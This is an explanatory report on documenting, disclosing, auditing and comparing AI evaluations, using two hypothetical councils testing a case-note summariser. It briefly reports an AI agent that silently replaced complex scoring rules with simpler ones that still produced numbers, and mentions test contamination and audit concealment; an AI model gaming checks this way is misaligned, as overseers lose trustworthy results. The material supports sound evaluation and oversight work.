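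This check is easy to pass, since an entry for an ordinary benchmark needs only two values filled in. Pape and colleagues' 16.6-point gap arose even with the same decoding settings, so passing doesn't guarantee that a rerun would match. But if an entry fails, a second team would have to guess the missing values to rerun the evaluation.

The cards have no grades or pass marks. In research mode, users see the name of each missing field. In summary mode, which is meant for regulators and other non-specialists, users instead see a sentence describing what is missing, for example that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

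### An audit of public results

Reuel and colleagues used the cards to audit public reporting as it stood in June 2026. Their audit covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The abstract gives 101,843 results and the body 101,955, and the two also disagree on whether there were 10 or 12 interviews. The body has three main findings:

- Of 50,461 result entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.
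- The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled.
- Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party.

For 180 pairs with results from both developers and independent evaluators, the developers' entries had none of the basic reproducibility fields, while the independent entries had 16.6% of them on average.

The second figure, 10.7%, needs the most caution. It is three fields out of 28, and a benchmark fills some of those three just by having a score. Many of the other fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no description there, even if it was well documented elsewhere, so the figure partly reflects how much of the collection the project had completed.

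A similar doubt applies to the first figure, since a paper may give the temperature in an appendix that the contributor never copied. Reuel and colleagues argue that the patterns come from the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That fairly describes what a user of aggregated results can find, but it is weaker evidence of what the original testers wrote down.

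The third finding means readers can almost never check a result against a second one. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups, though what a gap of that size means depends on the test. Developers were the only source of results for 15.1% of the pairs on benchmarks of AI agents, but for 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

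The live site now uses different definitions. In November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* counted 134,652 result entries and put the share with at least one undisclosed set-up item at 78%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 96.5% reported in June, because both the list of items and the collection of results had changed. One of the site's guides still said that only about 3% of scores had complete set-up documentation, which is close to the 3.5% implied by the June figure. The Coalition advises readers to cite the snapshot they saw. Percentages quoted without a date will eventually differ from those on the site.

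### Recording the test itself

Every Eval Ever describes runs. Two other formats describe the test, which stays the same from one run to the next.

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) offer a 27-item questionnaire about who made an evaluation, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how far to trust it. Their factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, records that it has 80 questions, that GPT-4 judges the answers, and that its judgements agree with human preferences 80% of the time. It also includes a warning that the judge prefers certain styles. If Eastmoor and Calderby used the same test, they could share one factsheet and each attach their own run record. Most of the answers are free text, though, so software can do little with them beyond checking that they exist.

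*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a format that describes a test precisely enough for software to act on. The format separates the problem from the solution. The councils could publish a problem file containing the notes, the required form of the output and the metric. Each supplier would then submit a solution file with its tool, outputs and scores, and software could check that the solution file contained everything the problem file required.

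Benjelloun and colleagues tried the format on five benchmark papers. An AI agent converted each paper into a description, covering 97.4% of the fields on average on its first attempt. They then had an agent write new test code from the description alone, with up to three prompts from a human. It implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly, compared with 90% when it worked from the original paper. The entire difference came from one benchmark on brain scans, where the agent got 85.7% of the metrics right from the description and 50% from the paper. The trial suggests that such a description can be enough to rebuild a test, but a difference on one benchmark is weak evidence that it works better than the paper.

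Rebuilding a test from a description is closer to what ACM calls replicability than to rerunning the original code. It carries its own risk, because the agent sometimes replaced a complicated scoring rule with a simpler one, and the resulting program would still run and print a number.

### Assurance cases: from a result to a claim

A run record contains a score but not the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, and Every Eval Ever has no dedicated field for that conclusion. An assurance case records conclusions of any kind, and a safety case records conclusions about safety. The standard definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) ties a safety case to a given application in a given operating environment, and the safety case's owners are supposed to maintain it until the system is retired.

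*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Each part has a type and a numbered identifier. Besides claims, arguments and evidence, there are warrants, which state what a step depends on, and defeaters, which record what could undo a claim. A small case for Eastmoor might look like this:

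- Claim 1: Eastmoor can use the tool for adult social care notes if a social worker checks every summary.
- Claim 1.1: The summaries are accurate enough to serve as drafts.
- Evidence 1.1: The record of the March test, with a score of 0.92.
- Warrant 1.1: The 100 test notes resemble the notes that staff handle now.
- Defeater 1.1: The supplier has changed the model since March.
- Claim 1.2: Social workers find the serious errors that remain.
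- Evidence 1.2: None yet.

The gap at the end is hard to miss when the argument is written out like this, but it would be easy to gloss over in a memo. The RobotCorp case is also explicit about its limits. Its claim is only that someone could argue the agent is safe to deploy once the planned controls are in place and the evidence has met its objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

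Machine-readable assurance cases exist. Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The Object Management Group, a standards body, has published a common data model for them, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists SACM's core concepts as claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses SACM for robot software and names traceability from the argument to the evidence files as one of its distinctive features. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats cases as networks of linked text, which allows quantitative analysis of their structure.

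The *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, is a free tool that guides users through building assurance cases for AI, including cases about fairness or explainability. Its makers admit that doing this well may take a lot of time and organisational capacity. A small council would probably need to start from someone else's template.

It would be fairly easy to join the two kinds of structure by putting the identifier of a run record in the evidence part of a case. If Eastmoor then corrected its March score, software could flag every claim that rested on the old one. It could also detect Defeater 1.1 by comparing the version in the record with the version now in use, so nobody would have to remember it. This would help with the problem that AI systems keep changing, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI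 Systems* says earlier work handled poorly. A person who knows the notes would still have to check Warrant 1.1.

### What a record of a live service would need

The main objection to these schemas is that they describe how models perform on tests, while a council is responsible for a whole service. Suppose two councils use the same tool, which makes 80 errors in every 1,000 statements. In the first council, social workers catch 90% of the errors before a summary enters the case file, and in the second they catch half. Eight errors per 1,000 statements then reach the file in the first council and 40 in the second, but the two councils' records could be identical under Every Eval Ever.

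Even the technical part doesn't quite fit. A record describes a single model, and a tool that transcribes a conversation and then summarises it may well contain two. The project plans to support such combinations but hadn't done so by July 2026. For a service like Eastmoor's, a schema would need at least these extra fields:

| Part of the service | Fields to add |
|---|---|
| Product | Product version, each model inside it, the supplier's prompt, date of the last change |
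| Users | Their roles and training, and the share of eligible staff who use the tool |
| Workflow | Where the output goes, whether staff have the original notes in front of them, what happens when the tool fails |
| Data | Types of case, languages, dates, groups left out, how staff chose the sample |
| Human review | Minutes spent on each summary, share of summaries edited, planted errors found out of those planted |
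| Outcomes | Errors found in case files, corrections that people asked for, harm reported, period covered |
| Requirement | The standard the tool had to meet, who set it and when |

Some of these are numbers that councils could compare. Minutes per summary would be useful to compare because checking times varied widely in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study. Others, such as the workflow, need a sentence or two of free text, which would be hard to compare automatically unless the councils first agreed on a short list of options.

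Adding the fields to Every Eval Ever would be difficult under its present rules. Batzner and colleagues admitted a field only if an existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and they expected others to be able to supply it. These rules kept the schema practical, but hardly anyone publishes the share of planted errors that reviewers find, so that field would fail the first rule. Councils could put it in the schema's space for additional details, but the validator has no fixed fields to check there, and each council would soon use its own name for it. A separate module for public services, with its own compulsory fields and a link to the ordinary run record, looks more promising.

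The outcome fields would need the most careful definitions. If Calderby reports two errors in its case files and Eastmoor reports 30, Calderby may have the better service, or it may have checked very few files. Each error count therefore needs to appear with the number of files someone checked against the original notes.

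## Evaluation reports: what is disclosed and what is withheld

Eastmoor could fill in every field of such a record and still be unable to publish it, because the item-level file contains confidential case notes. AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. When they release a model, they usually publish a model report, also called a system card, describing how they tested it. Outsiders often have nothing else to judge the tests by, and they usually can't tell whether a gap in the report is an oversight or a sensible precaution.

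### Reasons to withhold

Publishing a test can ruin it, because models learn from text collected online and the questions and answers may end up in their training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that this happened to a well-known set of programming problems taken from open-source projects. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it, so rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test.

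In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute warns that developers can use released test questions to generate similar ones for training. The institute therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially.

Other details could help people misuse a model. A full account of how testers got past its safeguards would also serve as instructions for doing so.

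Law and contracts restrict publication too. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists privacy law, trade secrets and export controls, the last of which may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Outside assessors usually work under individually negotiated confidentiality terms, and companies sometimes don't disclose who the assessors were.

These are good reasons to withhold test questions, attack methods and case notes, but not to leave out how many questions a test had or how many times the company ran it.

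### STREAM, a disclosure checklist

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, and its 28 criteria fall into six categories:

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
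|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test measures, which scores would cause concern, a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, who or what graded the answers, how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs |
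| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, disagreements among staff |

"Elicitation" means the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for instance by rewording prompts or giving it tools. If testers made little effort, a low score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

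A report earns half a point on a criterion if it includes all the minimum information, and one point if it also includes all or most of the additional information listed for that criterion. On uncertainty, for example, the minimum is a margin of error, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Eastmoor's bare "92% accurate" would score 0. Adding a 95% confidence interval would raise this to 0.5, and stating that the council ran the test five times would raise it to 1. Assessors grade each test separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which they can apply once to the whole report.

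The information must be in the report itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts but the company's report doesn't repeat them, the company gets no credit.

Companies don't lose points for omitting sensitive details if the report says they gave them to an independent party, and that party vouches for them. When a company uses this option, readers can tell that it left the details out as a precaution and not by oversight.

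McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a test unless the report fully satisfies every criterion, but they award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. A perfect score would not show that the model is safe or that the test was good. A company could run a badly designed test, describe it in full and satisfy the standard, though readers could then see what was wrong with it.

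### What three companies reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. It counts 23 criteria instead of 28, probably because some are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Included | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on a virology test; a clear account of changes to another test | Confidence intervals on the virology test |
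| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the virology test; thresholds for individual tests | Confidence intervals on the virology test; a sample question from a private test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores |

All three companies used versions of the same virology test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and each report left out something that another included. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. Some of the missing details, such as human scores, were already in the benchmarks' own papers.

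A missing detail can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a format in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned departing from it. But the example shows why a report should state the answer format and explain what the results may fail to show because of it.

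All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how the results would combine to raise or lower its overall judgement of risk. Its report also described a private test of 33 questions so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan.

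Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before it existed, so the grading was not a test of compliance. Two of the three researchers graded most of the tests independently, then all three settled the differences, occasionally by majority vote. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object. They still think reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades. They don't report how often the two graders agreed, though STREAM asks companies that use human graders to do so.

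The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one developer's report that mentioned expert-designed tests and red-teaming but gave no details or numerical results.

Nobody appears to have published STREAM grades for a 2026 report, so it is unclear how much the standard has changed practice. Some recent reports do include the kind of detail it calls for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the output limit for each call to the model and states that the testers used each model's recommended sampling settings and highest reasoning effort, and ran every automated benchmark three times. These details would count towards the criteria on elicitation and uncertainty, but a single report does not show a trend.

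### Who should see what

A company can share a detail with a limited group instead of publishing it or withholding it from everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The document draws on discussions with experts and reflects the early thinking of the Forum's member companies.

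| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general method, models tested, a harmless sample task, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods, detailed interpretation, elicitation |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

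Both the Forum and STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) recommend publishing a sample question with anything dangerous removed, but none of the three companies provided one in their 2025 reports. They differ on elicitation methods. Under STREAM, a company should publish these in detail unless they are sensitive. The Forum reserves them for trusted networks because its experts could not agree on publication, although many favoured it. A company that follows the Forum's advice could therefore lose points under STREAM, unless an independent party vouches for what it left out.

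The right tier can also depend on the result. Some of the Forum's experts want more openness when a company claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check that claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a sensible precaution, but it skews the public record because reassuring results will tend to be the most detailed. Anyone who pools published results would need to account for this skew.

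The Canadian institute starts from the opposite presumption. Under the Forum's scheme, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. ISED's post recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with deliberate exceptions for hazardous datasets, methods of attack and test questions that might leak into training. At a minimum, evaluators should report:

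- what the test is for and which uses of the model it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the model or system, with its version and settings
- uncertainty and other limits on interpretation
- any conflicts of interest

When evaluators can't share a dataset, they should explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. A few invented case notes with marked summaries would be enough to show readers which kinds of error Eastmoor's reviewers looked for.

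The post also explains why a score needs a margin of error. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

### What assessors should keep

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreement between the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare.

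Much of the guidance is about record-keeping and asks for most of what a reproducible package contains. It also asks evaluators to keep separate logs for any AI grader, label each run as a trial, a development run or a final test, and note which settings they tried and abandoned. Without that history, an outsider can't tell whether a score came from one planned run or was the best of 30.

The network also wants evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Its rule of thumb is to use two to five questions for early exploration, 70–80% of the test for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. On a 100-item test, this split would leave only 20 to 30 items for the final score, which is very few.

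It covers only existing tests that software or an AI model can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. This excludes much of the evidence that companies have most reason to withhold. The network also does not say which steps evaluators should prioritise if they can't do them all. Still, keeping logs is useful even when they can't be published, because an independent assessor may be able to examine them later.

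### Vouching for hidden evidence

Financial auditors examine confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, with four levels indicating how much confidence readers should place in an auditor's conclusion.

| Assurance level | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
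| 1. Limited | Several model versions through an API for a few weeks or months, plus some internal documents | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months of deeper access to key systems, with internal records, sample logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
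| 3. High | Full access to all models for several years, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most to readers of model reports. At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, examines how it decided to release the model, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. These checks can reveal that a company published only its most favourable results. The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.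 Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when it was published.

STREAM would be stronger if it required independent parties that vouch for withheld details to state their assurance level. Otherwise, a statement such as "We have seen the elicitation methods" could mean either that the assessor read a two-page summary or that it repeated the tests.

To protect secrets, auditors might work on the company's premises, use monitored devices or run tests in a secure computing environment. A secure environment can also stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for them next time. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, though only with small models that were not in commercial use.

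The auditor would produce different versions of the report. Directors, relevant executives and sometimes regulators would get the full text, while other staff and government bodies would get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor would record the company's objections and how they were handled.

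A company might still quote only the flattering parts. To guard against this, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, and issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio reports that it had two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. Readers can therefore see that the assessors had about a week, less than is typical even at level 1, and did not test the product as customers would use it.

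### A verdict or the data

A verdict, even a trustworthy one, doesn't let readers reanalyse the evidence behind it. Suppose an auditor confirms Eastmoor's 92%. The third council can now trust the figure, but it would need the summaries and notes to count how often the tool leaves out a change of medication. Batzner and colleagues needed the answers themselves, which the official records contained, to discover that one model's zero came from blank answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports an audit of another programming test, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks were broken, which nobody could have found from the scores alone.

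A verdict alone does add less to shared knowledge than an open record would, but an open record is often unavailable. For confidential case notes or hazardous test questions, the realistic alternative to a verdict is relying on the company's own account. Open records also lose some of their value once models have trained on the questions in them. An auditor with level 2 access may also see release decisions and discarded test runs that no company would put in a public dataset.

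A more serious weakness is that nobody has shown how trustworthy the verdicts are, and hardly anyone has measured how often auditors agree. Companies also usually choose and pay their own assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes banning payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes for more work would still have a reason to be lenient. Publishing the data would let sceptics check the calculation without trusting anyone's motives.

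Auditors can narrow the gap by publishing, along with the verdict, one line per test item that gives the score and type of error but not the text. Readers could then recalculate the margin of error or see how Eastmoor's errors were spread. If auditors gave several models the same test, readers could also see whether the models failed on the same items. Readers still couldn't discover that a reference answer was wrong. Another auditor would need access to the full records to find that kind of mistake. Under the proposal, auditors are expected to document their work well enough for a second auditor to repeat the key steps.

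Some information also needs to be withheld only temporarily. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share details of a model's weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Evaluators could similarly publish private test questions that are neither hazardous nor personal once they retire a test, since leaks into training data would no longer matter much. Outsiders could then check the evaluators' earlier conclusions, though most of the models would probably have been replaced by then.

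## Comparability: when two results can be set side by side

Suppose Eastmoor and Calderby publish everything about their tests that the law allows. The third council can now see how each figure was produced, but it still has to work out whether it can compare them. To do so, it needs to know how uncertain each score is, and both tests must have measured the same quality, drawn the same boundary around the system, used similar cases, marked them against equivalent reference answers and applied the same scoring rule.

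### The two councils against the conditions

The two results can't be compared because they measure different qualities. Eastmoor counted correct statements, while Calderby asked whether reviewers would accept the summary. Other problems could remain even if both measured the same quality. Suppose Calderby rechecks its 100 summaries by counting correct statements, as Eastmoor did, and gets 89% to Eastmoor's 92%.

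The mix of cases could explain the whole gap. Suppose the tool gets 94% of statements right on routine reviews and 84% on safeguarding enquiries, where people's accounts often conflict. If 80 of Eastmoor's 100 sets of notes came from routine reviews, its overall score would be 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 84, or 92%. If Calderby's notes were split evenly, its score would be 89%, even though the tool performed identically on each kind of case in both places. If the councils had reported the two kinds separately, a reader could have worked out what each council would have scored on the same mix.

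The reference answers may differ too. Eastmoor's reviewers marked each summary against the written notes, while Calderby's might have asked the social worker who made the visit. If the notes name the wrong medicine and the summary repeats it, Eastmoor's reviewers would mark the statement correct and Calderby's would mark it wrong. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first measures whether the summary is faithful to the notes and the second measures whether the record is true. The scoring rules may also differ, since Eastmoor's analyst was lenient about dates and Calderby's reviewers might not have been.

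Evaluators can easily overlook the boundary of what they are testing. Eastmoor scored the tool's unedited drafts, but Calderby could have scored drafts that social workers had already edited. If the social workers had fixed half the errors, a tool with 92% accuracy would have scored 96%, and nobody could correct for the difference later unless Calderby had kept the unedited drafts. The same problem arises when one council tests the supplier's whole product and another tests only the model inside it, or when the councils use different configurations.

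### Whether a gap is more than chance

Two scores from limited samples will usually differ a little even if the systems are equally good. Suppose one system gets 80% and another gets 75%, each on its own set of items. The standard error measures how much the gap between them would typically vary from one pair of samples to the next:

standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. With 200 items each, the standard error is √(0.16/200 + 0.1875/200), or about 4.2 percentage points, so the five-point gap is 1.2 standard errors. Two equally accurate systems would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. With 5,000 items each, the standard error falls to 0.83 points and the same gap is 6 standard errors, which practically rules out chance. Researchers usually look for a gap of about 2 standard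 errors, which would take roughly 530 items each.

The formula assumes that the two systems faced different items. If they faced the same 200, only the items on which they disagree matter. Suppose the better system alone was right on 14 items and the other alone was right on 4. The standard error is then √(18 − 10²/200)/200, or 2.1 points, and the gap is 2.4 standard errors. A shared test set can therefore settle a comparison that two separate sets of the same size would leave open, but only if someone has kept the score for each item.

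The formula also assumes that each item is a separate piece of evidence. Eastmoor and Calderby each marked 1,000 statements, but these came from only 100 summaries at each council. Putting 1,000 into the formula makes their three-point gap 2.3 standard errors. The gap would be 0.7 standard errors if every error were in a summary that was wrong from start to finish, and 6 if the errors were spread as evenly as possible across the summaries. The third council can't tell which is closer to the truth without the results for each summary.

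Which uncertainty matters also depends on what the reader wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to the statistics of AI tests in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* explains that the guide separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions in a test) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider range of similar questions). Generalised accuracy is less certain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. In NIST's data on 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A council nearly always wants generalised accuracy, because it already has the results for its 100 old sets of notes and needs to know how a system will perform on new ones.

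Fixed thresholds are a weak test of whether two results differ, because they ignore sample size and relative error rates. Evaluation Cards flag two results for the same model and benchmark if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. On a scale from 0% to 100%, that means more than five points, however many items each party used. If two parties draw separate samples of 200 items for a model whose true accuracy is 80%, their scores will differ by more than five points about a fifth of the time through chance alone. With 5,000 items each, scores of 80% and 76% are nearly five standard errors apart but are not flagged. Scores of 99% and 95% are not flagged either, although the second score means five times as many errors.

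Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores sampling variance and list different thresholds for different metrics as a possible extension. Their rule makes more sense when both parties ran the same items, because the gap then comes from the set-up or from randomness in the model's answers. But the share of results that exceeded the threshold in their audit is a poor estimate of how many really conflict. A better rule would check separately whether a gap is larger than chance would explain and whether it is large enough to matter to a user.

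### Construct validity

Two tests can meet every condition for comparability and still measure the wrong thing. If both councils count correct statements on the same notes by the same rules, their scores will be comparable, but neither score will show that a fall was left out. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the makers of language model benchmarks deal with this. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

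The reviewers split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A benchmark can go wrong at any of the three:

- **Phenomenon:** 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning.
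- **Task:** Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial ones.
- **Metric:** Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. This is a loose count, because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

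The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its newest articles are from 2024. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.524, so another team might have produced somewhat different percentages. The broad pattern would probably be the same, since few of the weaknesses are borderline.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on their findings. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, guard against leaks into training data, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Eastmoor could have used this list before its test. It presumably wanted to measure whether social workers can rely on the summaries, but counting correct statements measures only part of that. To show why representative items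 matter, Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it handles awkward ones. Similarly, a summarising tool could score better on tidy, invented case notes than on real ones.

Scores themselves provide some evidence of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second requirement is hard to meet. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, including four "economic" ones that imitated paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. Across 96 model configurations, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The economic benchmarks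 correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and they formed no distinct group under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A buyer who sees a high score for "professional work" may therefore be seeing mostly general ability.

### The case for common tests and the case for local ones

People disagree about what kind of test to run in the first place. Those who want common tests reason roughly like this:

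1. When two scores differ, the cause may lie in the systems or in the tests.
2. Only giving every system the same test in the same way rules out the tests.
3. Buyers and regulators compare systems, so they need common tests.

Those who prefer local tests begin with the decision a council has to make:

1. The council needs to know whether a tool is good enough for its own cases, staff and procedures.
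2. The tool's performance depends on all three.
3. A common test leaves them out, and its scores are a poor guide to performance in use.

American educators have argued for decades about when test results can be compared. States set their own tests to match their own curricula, but parents and politicians also want to compare pupils across the country. The National Research Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999) says that a test supports conclusions about pupils only if it adequately samples the knowledge it is supposed to represent and pupils always take it under the same conditions. Advocates of common tests rely heavily on the need for standard conditions, while those who favour local tests rely on the need to sample the right things.

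A clean comparison requires common tests, but using them doesn't guarantee that the comparison will cover anything a council needs to know. The argument for local tests depends on an empirical claim about prediction.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance (cited in Tiedrich, 2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*). The causes include inflated scores and test conditions that differ from real use.

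Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested a narrower kind of prediction. They ran 23 open models on four popular common-sense benchmarks, cleaned-up versions of each, and eight other tasks that should need the same common sense. They checked whether adding the benchmark scores to model size and scores on three unrelated benchmarks helped predict the task results of a model family left out of the calculation. The clearest gains were on only two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about the physical plausibility of stories. Results on sarcasm and one other social task remained hard to predict. The cleaned-up benchmarks didn't predict better than the originals, and benchmarks of social reasoning were not especially good at predicting results on social tasks.

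Zhu's results are more favourable to common tests. With correlations as high as 0.79, a model's scores on some benchmarks are a good guide to its scores on others. Some of this correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, and release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. The correlations would probably be less useful to a council choosing between three products launched in the same year.

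Neither study measured performance in use. Zhu predicted one benchmark from others, and the further tasks that Gevers and Daelemans chose were short tests, some with fewer than 70 items. Their evidence supports using shared tests to separate strong models from weak ones, but it gives much less support for concluding that a tool with a good score on those tests is safe for Eastmoor's notes.

If Eastmoor runs two rival tools on its own notes, with the same reviewers, the test is both local and comparable. The dispute is limited to comparisons across councils, such as when the third council wants to compare Eastmoor's tool with one that only Calderby has tested.

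### A shared core, inserted cases and profiles

As a compromise, every council could run a complete common test and a separate local one. The National Research Council concluded that a similar arrangement could give schools a common measure, although states would have to weigh its drawbacks. Pupils would take the whole national test under standard conditions and answer the state's own questions at about the same time. The state could count some national questions towards its own score to save effort. Similarly, each council could test the tool on the same 200 invented sets of notes, using a fixed marking guide, and then on real notes of its own.

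The two results may disagree. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared trends on American state tests with trends on a national test for the same states, subjects and years. The state tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years. One possible reason is that schools face consequences for their results on the state tests and teach to them. With AI, the pressure may instead be on the common tests, since suppliers advertise their scores on those and may never see a council's own tests. Both tests can still be useful when they disagree. The paper found that combining the two could estimate national progress more accurately than the national test alone, because the national test used small samples and its trends were imprecise.

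An approach that takes less work is to insert a few common cases into every local test. The US Congress asked the National Research Council whether this would work for schools, and its committee concluded that under most circumstances it would not produce comparable scores for individual pupils. A handful of questions gives an unreliable score and may not represent the full test. Pupils may also answer the same question differently depending on the questions around it, the time of year and how much the result matters to them.

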